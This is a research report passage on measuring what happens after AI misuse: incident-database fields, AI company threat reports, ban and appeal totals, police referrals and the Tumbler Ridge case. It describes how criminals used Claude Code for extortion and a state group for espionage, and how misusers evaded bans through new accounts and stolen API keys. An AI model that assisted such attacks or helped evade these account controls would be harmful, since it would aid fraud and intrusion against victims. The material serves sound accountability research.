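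The AIID also defines an incident differently from a misuse episode. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A fraudster who used a chatbot only to correct the spelling in scam emails has misused AI under the definition used here, but the case would probably not count as an incident. Their guide includes near misses, such as a voice-clone scam that a bank employee stopped in time. It usually leaves out harm that a system's own safeguards prevented, so an attempted fraud that a chatbot refused to help with would probably not qualify either. Such attempts seldom end in court, so a conviction rate calculated from the AIID would be somewhat higher than one that included them.

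### Who counts as a deployer

If the AIID records a perpetrator at all, it usually lists them as the deployer. The guide defines a deployer as the person or organisation that selected, operated, implemented, authorised or intentionally used the system. This covers both a police force that runs facial recognition software and a criminal who clones a voice. The role is only alleged, because the AIID collects public allegations and does not decide whether they are true.

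The field makes more sense for product failures, where the main question is which organisation ran the system. *Why We Need to Know More*, an earlier comparison of incident databases, shows the same emphasis. Under responsible parties, it lists three entries for the AIID (the system's developer, named entities and the party responsible for the AI system) and only the operator for AIAAIC. A fraudster can be an operator, but the label does not show whether anyone has identified the fraudster.

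In many misuse cases, incident databases describe the deployer without giving a name. The AI Incident Database's *Cybercriminals* page lists incidents that have that word as a deployer tag, sometimes alongside others. One is a January 2020 fraud in which a caller with a cloned voice reportedly persuaded a bank manager in Hong Kong to authorise transfers of $35 million. Emirati investigators believed that at least 17 people took part. The entry has three deployer tags, "cybercriminals", "scammers" and "transnational fraud rings", which all describe the same group. Counting tags would therefore give the wrong number of perpetrators, and the tags do not show whether the investigators had identified any of them.

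More specific tags can also mislead. The deployers listed for an alleged investment scam against an Australian analyst include two company names, APPC Capital Singapore and Thackeray Mines and Minerals. A company name used in a scam may be false or stolen, so it does not show that anyone has identified the people behind it. One deployer listed for a phishing campaign that imitated Australian government services is "MCTO3001", which appears to be a tracking code for an unnamed group. A coder should treat that tag as attributing the campaign to a group, not as identifying the people in it.

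Daniel Atherton, an editor and one of the guide's two writers, said in a profile published by the AI Incident Database that it can be hard to establish details such as who exactly deployed the technology. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) proposes ways to handle uncertainty about an incident's cause, severity, extent of harm and technical details. A study of outcomes would need similar rules for uncertainty about the offender.

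Editors used to mark such gaps with tags like "unknown scammers", but the rule in the 2026 guide is to omit routine "unknown" tags. This makes the entity lists tidier, but a fall in the number of "unknown" deployers after October 2026 may reflect the new rule rather than better identification. Atherton and McGregor warn that entity counts reflect current tagging practice and can change when editors clean up old records. A researcher should therefore save a dated copy of the database and use the articles to code whether the deployer was identified.

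### What the response tag records

The AIID's response tag is designed to record official public statements about incidents, not what happened to offenders. The database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* defines a response as a statement from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system, which should explain what happened, why, and what that party will do about it. *Introducing AI Incident Responses* presents these statements as a step towards a knowledge base of good safety practice. It is reasonable to ask a company whose product has failed for such a statement, but in a misuse case the deployer may be a fraudster, who is unlikely to publish one.

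The AIID applies this definition loosely in one of its own examples, accepting a response from Facebook, which was not the deployer, because the company had a duty to protect its users. A US-based media outlet called The BL had reportedly run a network of fake Facebook accounts with AI-generated profile photos. Facebook announced that it had removed 610 accounts that originated in Vietnam and the US, and 39 others in a separate network from Georgia. A response can therefore contain evidence of a ban, but the tag does not separate bans from apologies or technical explanations.

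Richards and colleagues checked how editors had used the tag. They found it on 163 reports, which covered 48 of the 962 incidents (5 per cent). One incident had 28 tagged reports, and 25 incidents had only one. The researchers read all 638 reports attached to the 48 incidents and concluded that 97 per cent of the tagged reports did not meet the AIID's definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators. In others, a company answered a journalist's question, often by blaming a customer or a supplier.

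The paper puts the official responses that met the definition at 5 out of 64 reports in its results section, but at 5 out of 163 in its discussion. The second total must be right, because it matches the finding that 97 per cent fell short, whereas a total of 64 would give 92 per cent. None of the official responses that the paper describes deals with the prosecution of a user. They came from Microsoft, about offensive tweets by its chatbot Tay; from the maker of a security robot that had hit a toddler; and from Google, about inaccurate historical images made by Gemini.

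The 2026 guide defines a response much more broadly, as any concrete action taken because of an incident, including an investigation, a correction, compensation, regulation or litigation. An arrest would probably fit this definition, which is an improvement for anyone interested in outcomes. But a software update fits it too, so the number of incidents with a response still does not show how often anyone held a perpetrator to account. Responses tagged under the old definition are also not comparable with new ones.

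### When one entry is not one episode

In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a report on people who had misused its Claude models. The AIID recorded the report as a single entry, Incident 1054, which covers four cases: a paid influence operation with more than 100 social media bots, an attempt to get into security cameras with leaked passwords, a recruitment fraud aimed at job seekers in Eastern Europe, and a beginner developing malware. Under the definition used here, these count as four episodes because nothing in the entry connects them.

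The AI Incident Database summary records that Anthropic banned the accounts involved. If each entry counts once, the bans in these four cases count as one. The effect on convictions could be larger. If a court later convicted only the recruitment fraudster, the conviction rate for these cases would be 100 per cent instead of 25 per cent. If nobody is ever convicted, the entry adds one case without a conviction to the total instead of four.

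Anthropic detected all four cases in March 2025, but the AIID dates the incident 23 April. A researcher who measured the time to an arrest from that date would start counting too late for every case in the entry.

Incident 1201 also combines extortion campaigns, North Korean schemes to get IT jobs and ransomware sales in one record. Such entries could badly affect a study of AI hacking, because company reports are an important source of misuse cases. Mengesha and colleagues had a related problem, because some AIID entries contained hundreds of instances of the harm they were studying and others only one.

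Splitting entries is not always enough, because the AIID can also count the same conduct twice. The 2026 guide allows an entry for a whole campaign alongside separate entries for events within it, if both are useful. This helps readers look up a particular event, but a researcher calculating a rate has to keep either the campaign entry or the event entries and remove the other.

AIM can split one episode into several entries. It groups articles with a four-day window, so a report of an arrest months after the crime can become a new incident. AIM's entry on the two New York deepfake defendants has "arrested" in its title, which shows that an arrest can be the main event in a record.

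Splitting one episode into several incidents can make the arrest rate too high and the conviction rate too low. Suppose police make arrests in two of ten episodes, and both cases later end in conviction. The correct arrest and conviction rates are both 20 per cent. If the database records each arrest and each conviction as a new incident, it will have 14 entries. Four of them mention a person whom police have caught, which gives an arrest rate of 28.6 per cent. Only two mention a conviction, which gives a conviction rate of 14.3 per cent.

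No single correction factor can fix this, because the number of duplicate entries depends on how long each case was in the news. It is safer to search the whole database for names, places and victims, then link all entries about the same episode before calculating anything. Cases without a named suspect will be harder to link, so some duplicates will probably remain.

### Fields in AIAAIC and the added taxonomies

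*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a University of Waterloo study, reproduces AIAAIC's field definitions as of September 2024. Each entry had fields for its identification number, headline, type, year, country and sector; the system and its developer, deployer, technology and purpose; and what brought the matter to public attention, the issues it raised and the harm it caused. An arrest might be recorded if it was how the public learned of the case, but there was no separate field for what happened afterwards.

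AIAAIC's deployer field is even less suited to finding perpetrators than the AIID's. Under the definitions in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, the field could name the person or organisation that managed the system from day to day, or the platform that hosted or carried it. For a deepfake spread on a social network, the deployer could be the network. Treating every completed deployer field as an identified perpetrator would therefore include many cases in which the offender was still anonymous.

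Outside researchers have applied taxonomies to the AI Incident Database that add detail about risks and harms, but not about legal outcomes. The database's *MIT* page lists automatically generated labels for 988 incidents and places 283 of them, or 29 per cent, under malicious actors and misuse. Of these, 193 are labelled fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and 84 are labelled disinformation, surveillance and influence. The fraud group also includes humiliating sexual images and students who cheat with AI, so the label does not show whether the conduct was a crime.

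One of the MIT labels, "entity", gives the main cause of each incident as human, AI or other. This label can miss human perpetrators. The taxonomy labels 416 incidents as intentional, but in total it gives a human as the main cause of only 281 incidents and "other" for 8, so at least 127 intentional incidents must have AI as their main cause. The taxonomy allows AI to be the cause when a system generates harmful content, which could apply to a deepfake even though a person asked for it.

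MIT's tracker scores the severity of harm in ten categories, rates the quality of the information and lists the entities allegedly involved. A researcher could use the severity scores to find out whether police solve serious cases more often, but would first have to add the outcome of each case.

Another taxonomy comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group in Washington. Its coding is more careful in that two annotators classify each incident independently and others review their work. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page shows fields such as the sector, the level of autonomy and whether the incident happened during a test. It lists 16 incidents under law enforcement, which means that they occurred in that sector, not that police solved them.

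### Incidents with no known developer or deployer

Richards and colleagues used the AIID's developer and deployer fields to sort all 962 incidents. Both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5 per cent of incidents. Neither was known in 9.4 per cent, or about 90 incidents, and 80 per cent of those involved deepfakes, most of which had spread anonymously on social media. The researchers argue that social networks help to hide the people responsible, because users can share a fake under a pseudonym and without saying where it came from.

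This is useful evidence that the perpetrators of deepfakes are particularly hard to identify. However, the 9.4 per cent is a share of all AI incidents, including 41 crashes involving Tesla cars and many failures of commercial products, where the company is almost always known. To calculate the share of AI misuse in which the perpetrator is unknown, a study would have to remove these incidents from the denominator.

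The category also requires both the developer and the deployer to be unknown. It therefore excludes cases in which an anonymous fraudster used a well-known company's chatbot, because the developer was known. Such cases belong to the remaining 19.1 per cent, in which only one of the two was known. That group also includes incidents with a known deployer and an unknown developer, so adding it to the 9.4 per cent would overstate the share of incidents with an unknown deployer.

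The result also depends on what the researchers accepted as "known". They counted the tag "unknown-hacker" as an unknown deployer, but the field contains many other vague descriptions, such as "scammers". If they counted tags like that as known, the true share of anonymous offenders would be higher than their figure. Their figure could also be too high, because police may have identified someone after the AIID's editors completed the entry.

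The developer and deployer were the same in 45 per cent of all incidents, but in 33 per cent of the 48 incidents with a tagged response. Incidents in which neither was known made up 29 per cent of those with responses, about three times their share of the database. Richards and colleagues conclude that accountability does not necessarily increase when the responsible parties are identifiable.

That conclusion is plausible for technology companies, which were the known party in many of the incidents. It does not show that identifying a criminal has no effect on whether a court convicts them. In the deepfake cases, the responses mostly came from other people angry that nobody had been held responsible. One case at a New Jersey school had 21 tagged responses, many about what parents, officials and legislators did or demanded. More responses can therefore be a sign that the legal system has not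 dealt with the offender.

The study cannot provide a conviction rate because it did not code convictions and the AIID had no field for them. The study also warns that its percentages do not represent AI harm in general.

### What the Waterloo study counted as a sanction

The Waterloo study comes closer to measuring outcomes because it records what happened after the incidents. It covers 202 privacy and ethics incidents from AIAAIC, from 2023 and 2024. Two researchers coded the reports separately in weekly batches, then met to resolve their disagreements. They placed 74 incidents, or 37 per cent, under "sanctions or corrections".

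The category combines five types of consequence, so the 37 per cent figure is not a rate of punishment. One incident can have several of these consequences, so the numbers below add up to more than 74.

| Consequence | Incidents | Share of 202 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal action or penalty | 42 | 21% | Lawsuits, fines, arrests, expulsions, formal objections |
| Action by the developer | 20 | 10% | Content filters, privacy controls, security fixes |
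| Restriction or abandonment of AI | 17 | 8% | Switching off a feature, banning a tool |
| Help from a third party | 4 | 2% | A website that supports deepfake victims |
| Official investigation | 3 | 1% | An inquiry that an authority has announced |

At most 45 of the 74 incidents led to a legal action or an investigation, and that assumes none led to both. At least 29 led only to other consequences, such as a product change, a restriction on the use of AI or help for victims. These may prevent more harm than a prosecution would, but they do not show that a perpetrator faced any penalty.

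The 42 legal actions are the most relevant figure, but they are also a mixture. The examples in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* include a Dutch fine for the facial recognition company Clearview AI and a legal case in Texas over Meta's use of biometric data. Both concern how a company collected or used personal data, which this report does not count as misuse. A lawsuit also counts once someone files it, whether or not it succeeds. An expulsion is a school's decision and does not show whether prosecutors brought charges. The coding sheet would list these as separate outcomes for different kinds of defendant.

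The study attributed 51 incidents, or 25 per cent, to a malicious human, and found no information about the responsible party in 18. Its totals do not show how many of the 51 led to legal action. The number could be as high as 42, or 82 per cent. It is at least one, because the study mentions a man arrested for using AI to stalk a professor, with fake nude images and a chatbot that imitated her.

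The researchers put their coded dataset online, so it should be possible to calculate the exact share of cases involving a malicious person in which the study recorded some legal action. That share would not be a charge rate, because the action might be a civil suit against a platform or an arrest that did not lead to a charge.

The study's selection criteria create a larger problem. It included only incidents that were under formal investigation by a government authority or had caused significant public concern. A little-known case could therefore qualify only if it was being investigated, which probably makes legal action more common in the sample than in AIAAIC as a whole. Police, courts, regulators or other public authorities helped disclose 46 of the 202 incidents, so official involvement was sometimes the reason an incident became known.

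The sample also omitted many relevant entries. The researchers started with 622 AIAAIC reports and selected the 210 that carried a privacy or ethics label. They checked 20 of the unlabelled reports at random, and 12 met the study's definitions. They decided that these cases showed the same patterns as the ones they already had, which is a fair reason to stop when building a list of incident types but a weaker one when estimating a rate. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for the share of relevant cases among the unlabelled reports runs from 39 to 78 per cent, and nobody knows whether legal action was as common in the omitted cases as in the sample.

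The study also did not follow its cases for a fixed period. The researchers finished their analysis on 1 November 2024, so an incident from January 2023 had almost two years to reach a court, while one from September 2024 had two months at most. The study separately labels the 18 incidents for which reports gave no information about any consequence, but a case with a public backlash and an unreported arrest would appear only as a backlash. The 21 per cent figure is therefore best read as the share of these 202 incidents for which the available reports mentioned legal action.

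## What AI companies report: bans, attributions and police referrals

Incident databases depend on what journalists find out. AI companies can detect misuse that no journalist hears about, because anyone misusing a commercial model has to send requests to the company's system. They also know about account bans because they impose them. They publish some of this information in threat reports and some as transparency figures, which are totals of bans, appeals and reports to authorities. The threat reports contain the detail needed to code a case but cover few cases. The totals cover far more activity, but they count accounts, reports and requests instead of misuse episodes.

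### How a threat report comes about

In 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into computer networks, steal data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) estimates that the attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin. Anthropic banned the accounts, started building a classifier to detect such activity, and gave technical indicators to unnamed "key partners". The case study does not name the criminal or state how many accounts there were. On the coding sheet, this episode would be a "yes" for banned and "unknown" for referred and charged.

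Most cases start with the company's own detection systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to manipulate public opinion. The company found seven of them itself and two through tips. One tip came from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and the other from OpenAI, which had noticed an operator in Kenya returning to its platform.

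Investigators then work out what the account was for and who was behind it. Perpetrators sometimes reveal this themselves. Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their employers and job titles in conversations with Claude. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people in China who asked ChatGPT to edit work reports that set out their objectives and how they avoided detection on Facebook. An AI company sees much less once the material leaves its service, so Anthropic relies on public sources and data from other companies for what happens next.

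Companies vary in how confident they are in their attributions. Anthropic linked one operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, but it had only low confidence that a person recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of the agency. OpenAI could not establish which institution employed the people behind one of its two Chinese cases. A coder should record the company's level of confidence, because a low-confidence attribution may change when more evidence comes out.

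The last steps are the ban, the sharing of information and the decision to publish. Anthropic's September report says the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but that wording does not show which cases went to the police. The report also says the published cases are the most notable and novel, and are not typical misuse. An outcome rate calculated from them would therefore describe unusual cases, many of them involving foreign governments.

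Some of the published cases may not be misuse as defined here. The September report includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that they intended harm. Anyone coding these cases should exclude them or mark them as doubtful unless there is evidence of intent.

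### Outcomes in 18 published cases

The table below covers 18 cases: the nine influence operations and six hacking groups in Anthropic's September 2026 report, the two operations in OpenAI's June 2026 report, and the one in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026). Each number shows how many of the case studies state that fact.

| What the case study states | Anthropic, influence (9) | Anthropic, hacking (6) | OpenAI, influence (3) | All (18) |
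|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company banned or removed accounts | 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| The number of accounts | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| The country of origin or a known group | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| The legal name of a perpetrator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contact with a public authority about this case | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| An arrest, charge, conviction or sanction for the misuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two entries in the table required a judgement. The case study on the Emirati operation mentions one account at the start and several at the end, and the table uses the first figure. For three of the hacking groups, Anthropic gives only the languages the members speak, which the table does not count as naming a country.

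It is unknown whether anyone was prosecuted in any of the 18 cases, so the zeros in the last row do not mean that nobody was. Companies usually publish soon after they act, often before a prosecutor could have filed charges. It is also unknown whether 17 of the 18 cases were referred to the police. Anthropic may have contacted the police about several of them, but it mentions doing so in only one case study, about suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In that case, Anthropic says it "engaged government authorities, industry partners, and victims".

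Nor does the absence of names mean that nobody was identified. In at least five of the 18 cases, Anthropic appears to have known who at least one of the perpetrators was:

- The researchers who track Wagner confirmed the identities of people running a Russian operation in the Central African Republic.
- One of the people producing content for Russian state media was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova.
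- Anthropic linked one of the Iranian accounts to a director-level official at a state propaganda body.
- At least four people behind a campaign against the Iranian government worked for media outlets of an exiled opposition group.
- Two members of a Chinese hacking group were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and one of them was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a security company.

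The true identification rate is at least 5 out of 18, or 28 per cent, but counting only published names would give a rate of zero. Identification by a company is a weaker result than identification by the police, and a company can't test its evidence in court unless it sues, as Microsoft did in its civil case against the group it calls Storm-2139. That may be one reason why companies describe people by their jobs and online aliases rather than by name.

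The Kenyan case shows why not every sentence in these reports should be taken literally. Anthropic says it removed "the account and the organization behind it", but also says it does not know who the people were and has not identified the organisation responsible. The coder should enter "no" for identified, as of the report's date, and "yes" for banned, based on the account alone.

At least five of the 18 cases involve people whom Anthropic links to a government or its state media, and a conviction is unlikely in most of these. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known earlier example. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude to do much of the work of attacking about 30 organisations. The company banned the accounts and notified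 the authorities, who can use such reports to warn victims or prepare sanctions even if no court tries the hackers.

OpenAI's next report, in October 2026, also covered foreign influence operations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) briefly reports that the company banned accounts tied to a Russian operation with a front think tank in Latin America and to an Iranian one that placed almost 100 articles under false names. OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far such a campaign spreads. It had never disrupted an operation at that level before. Most of the operations in the table reached Category Three at most. The scale can help researchers compare the severity of cases by their reach, but it doesn't record what happened to the people behind them.

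### What a ban achieves

Bans are the only outcome that companies report regularly, so it matters how well they work. A ban can end a campaign early. For example, Anthropic removed the account behind about 70 fake news websites, which it traced to a French advertising agency, before the sites had built a real audience.

But banned users often come back. In October 2024 OpenAI reported on a Russian influence operation it called "Stop News". A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described new accounts from the same operation, which was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. The Kenyan operator had been active on both ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that perpetrators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Two companies can therefore both report the same episode, and a researcher who adds up their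 cases will count it twice.

In other cases the perpetrator has no account for the company to ban. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Closing the accounts would have cut off the customers whose keys were stolen. The theft also makes the perpetrator harder to identify, because the account details in the company's records are the customer's.

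Harm sometimes continues after an AI company bans the user. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The Next Web reported that the finished system ran on locally installed models, so banning the consultant's account did not affect it. A "yes" for banned on the coding sheet would be correct here, but readers could take it to mean that the surveillance had stopped.

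For these reasons, a study of accountability should not combine bans and convictions into one success rate, since a ban only removes access to a tool, often temporarily.

### Ban and appeal totals

AI companies ban far more accounts than appear in their threat reports. The totals for the first two periods below come from Anthropic (2025) and an August 2025 Anthropic update. Those for the third come from No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a website that collects companies' disclosures about account restrictions.

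| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

The low share of successful appeals is weak evidence that nearly all of the bans were justified. In the second half of 2025 there were about 28 bans for every appeal. Some banned users had no grounds for appeal, while others may have found it easier to open a new account or move to a competitor. The company also judges the appeals itself. An appeal decided in one half-year may concern a ban from the previous one, so the percentages are ratios of two totals and not true rates.

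The number of bans does not measure misuse either, because companies also close accounts for conduct that harms nobody, such as using the service from a country where it is not available. Bans more than doubled between the first and second halves of 2025, but the totals do not show whether this reflects more misuse, better detection, a wave of automated sign-ups or more users.

Counting accounts is a poor way to count people. The table above gives the number of accounts for eight of the nine influence operations, and the total is 41. One person in Bangladesh, who mass-produced fake news in support of a political party, had 29 of them. Counting each account as a perpetrator would make this person 71 per cent of the total. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accuses a single company, China's Moonshot AI, of using 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days to copy Claude's abilities. Counting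 accounts can also understate the number of people, because several people can share one login.

The number of accounts can also differ from the number of episodes. The 29 Bangladeshi accounts belonged to one campaign, which is one episode under the definition used here. But Anthropic's single case study on Russian state media covers four accounts in what Anthropic describes as four operations, and its Iranian case study covers three operations. Counting these operations separately would turn the nine influence cases into 14 episodes, which would affect any later conviction rate in the same way as the combined entries in the AI Incident Database.

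There is no reliable way to convert 1.45 million bans into a number of perpetrators. A company could help by publishing how many bans were for serious harm, how many separate users it believes were involved, and how many of those it reported to an authority.

### Child-safety reports and government requests

Child sexual abuse accounts for by far the most referrals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline between January and June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. The CyberTipline is a reporting hub run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025.

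The two companies' figures are from different years, and the companies have different products and numbers of users. Claude could not generate images, for example. Anthropic's figure also comes from comparing uploads with known abuse images, which would miss new ones. The gap between the figures therefore does not show that ChatGPT has 200 times as many offenders.

Even at a single company, the number of reports depends on the detection tool. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new image classifier, which it expected to flag 48 per cent fewer images than the old one while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) adds that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to show abuse, as those figures imply. A researcher who used flags to measure abuse would see a fall of nearly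 half when the company switched classifiers, even if the amount of abuse had not changed.

Some CyberTipline reports also don't involve AI misuse. Uploading an existing abuse image to a chatbot may be a serious crime, but the person did not necessarily use the AI to cause the harm. OpenAI's total does not separate these uploads from requests for an image model to make such pictures, which are clearly AI misuse.

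OpenAI also introduced a step below a ban. If someone tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT now shows a warning, and the company removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. A pause should not be counted as a ban, since the user gets access back.

Government requests for user data give some indication of what police do after a company reports a user. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 requests for account information such as names and email addresses, 146 for the content of conversations, and 28 in emergencies. The total of 794 is one for every 159 CyberTipline reports OpenAI made in the same period, so most of those reports did not lead an agency to ask OpenAI for more data within the half-year. The report may already have contained enough to find the user,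 or the agency may have asked the user's internet provider instead. One request can also cover several accounts.

Anthropic gives more detail for the second half of 2025:

| Type of request | Requests | Accounts | Requests where Anthropic provided data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of conversations | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Account information | 20 | 55 | 7 |
| Emergency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preservation of data | 7 | 29 | Not applicable |

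Governments sought data on at most 63 accounts, not counting preservation requests, in which they only ask the company not to delete data. In the same six months, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, about 23,000 for each one that a government asked about. The comparison is rough because some of the 63 accounts may never have been banned, some may have belonged to victims or witnesses, and the figures exclude national security requests and anything Anthropic volunteered to the police. Even so, it suggests that very few bans are followed by a police investigation that involves the AI company.

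### OpenAI's 200 police referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed in a post, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. As Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many users or conversations they came from, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many it had made in earlier quarters.

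The figure is a count, and rates can't be calculated from it alone. Calculating the share of referred users who were charged would also require the number charged. Calculating the share of dangerous users who were referred would require the number of dangerous users OpenAI found. The number of bans for violence would be a reasonable substitute for the number of dangerous users, but OpenAI did not publish that either.

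OpenAI says its referrals help disrupt violent plots, and links to two news stories as evidence. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who was accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

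These dates suggest that his detention began around 20 June, before the third quarter, so the best-documented referral is probably not one of the 200. It does show that a referral can lead to an arrest in another country, and how many organisations the information may pass through first. A researcher who looked only for a referral to the Brazilian police would have missed this case.

Whether such a case counts as AI misuse is also debatable. Someone who asks a chatbot to help plan a killing is trying to use it to cause harm, but someone who only confides in it is not. Both might be referred to the police, so the 200 referrals cannot all be counted as misuse, and OpenAI has not said how many involved misuse.

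OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but has not committed to publishing bans, legal outcomes or referrals by country. The most useful addition would be a table showing how many of one quarter's referrals led to a police visit, an arrest, a charge or no action within a year. The table would also need a column for "unknown", because the police may not always tell OpenAI what happened.

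### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for referral

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of violent content. Staff considered telling the Canadian police, but the company decided against it because it did not see an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, its threshold for a referral. It contacted the police only after the attack, when it also discovered that the attacker had opened a second account.

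Later that month OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria more flexible and would have referred the account under the new rules. It published its policy on 28 April in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The company still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but as Rijo explains, a user no longer has to specify a target, method and time. Trained staff review automated flags in context, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the same policy, OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones.

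The change makes referral figures from before and after February 2026 hard to compare. Even if OpenAI had published a total for the third quarter of 2025, a rise to 200 could mean either more threats or just a lower threshold for referring them.

If the attacker's use of ChatGPT counts as misuse, a coder would enter "yes" for banned in June 2025, "yes" for referred in February 2026, and the suspect's death as the other ending. Without the dates, the sheet would not show that the referral came too late.

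### Should companies refer more users to the police?

The main argument for more referrals is that they could prevent violence. A ban does nothing to stop a person who is already planning an attack, whereas the police can visit, take away weapons or arrange psychiatric help. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said after the Tumbler Ridge attack that OpenAI appeared to have had an opportunity to prevent it. Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have done so. The police would have had eight months to act, but they might have found no grounds to.

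Accountability is a separate argument for referrals, and it applies more to fraud and hacking than to threats. If a company bans a fraudster without telling anyone, the victims may never learn who was responsible, and the evidence may be deleted before an investigator asks for it. More referrals would also give researchers better data, since each one creates a file where an agency could record the outcome.

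The arguments against referring users to police are about privacy and mistakes. OpenAI said after the attack that referring too many people could harm them, for instance when police turn up unannounced at the home of a distressed young person. Under its principles for government requests, Anthropic challenges demands that are too broad and tells users about requests for their data unless the law or an emergency prevents it. In a voluntary referral, a company gives police information that no court has ordered it to hand over.

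False alarms are a serious problem because real plots are rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning an attack. An automated system that detects 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users would flag about 10,090 people, fewer than 1 per cent of whom would be planning an attack. Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms, but they see only the conversation and may mistake fiction, dark humour or despair for a plan. If the company lowers its threshold for reporting users to the police after failing to report an attacker, it will catch more real plots but also send the police to more innocent people.

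A referral that leaves out context can also mislead the police. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. The complaint is reasonable whether or not his client is guilty, because the replies could show whether the chatbot encouraged the user or whether he was using it to write a story. Companies could address this by handing over the whole exchange, although that would reveal even more about the user.

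Another worry is that people will stop confiding in chatbots if they think the police may read what they write. Some of them would have violent thoughts, and a chatbot might have persuaded them to get help. Others would move to a model on their own computer, where no company could detect a threat. This effect is plausible, but referral counts cannot measure its size.

AI companies have options between doing nothing and calling the police. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on hurting others, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. These steps are less intrusive than a police visit, but an alert is of little use if the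 parents are absent or are the intended victims.

The case for referring a user to police is strongest when the user seems likely to hurt someone soon, because failing to refer them could lead to deaths. Completed frauds and hacks are usually less urgent, so a company could preserve the evidence and wait for a legal request. How far to lower the threshold for referring threats depends largely on how many referrals are false alarms, and OpenAI has not published that number.

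## What court and regulatory records show

Court records give the charge, the verdict, the sentence and the date of each, which company reports usually leave out. A researcher can work backwards from these records to the misuse. But every criminal case found this way has a known defendant, because unsolved episodes rarely reach a court.

In the hypothetical set of 200 episodes used earlier, the overall conviction rate is the product of three other rates:

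60/200 identified × 40/60 charged × 25/40 convicted = 25/200 convicted, or 12.5%

Court records show only the conviction rate among charged cases, which is 62.5 per cent. If the same 40 charged cases came from 2,000 episodes of misuse instead of 200, the court records would be identical, but only 1.25 per cent of episodes would have led to a conviction.

### AI in US federal court opinions

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) examines 559 US federal court opinions, which are judges' written explanations of their rulings, from 2006 to 2026. The researchers searched GovInfo, the US government's public archive, and found 727 opinions that mentioned "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in the first ten pages. One researcher read each opinion and removed the 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute. The team developed the categories by hand, but a language model, GPT-5,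 sorted most of the opinions. In a random check of 50 opinions, kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.86 for the topic of the case.

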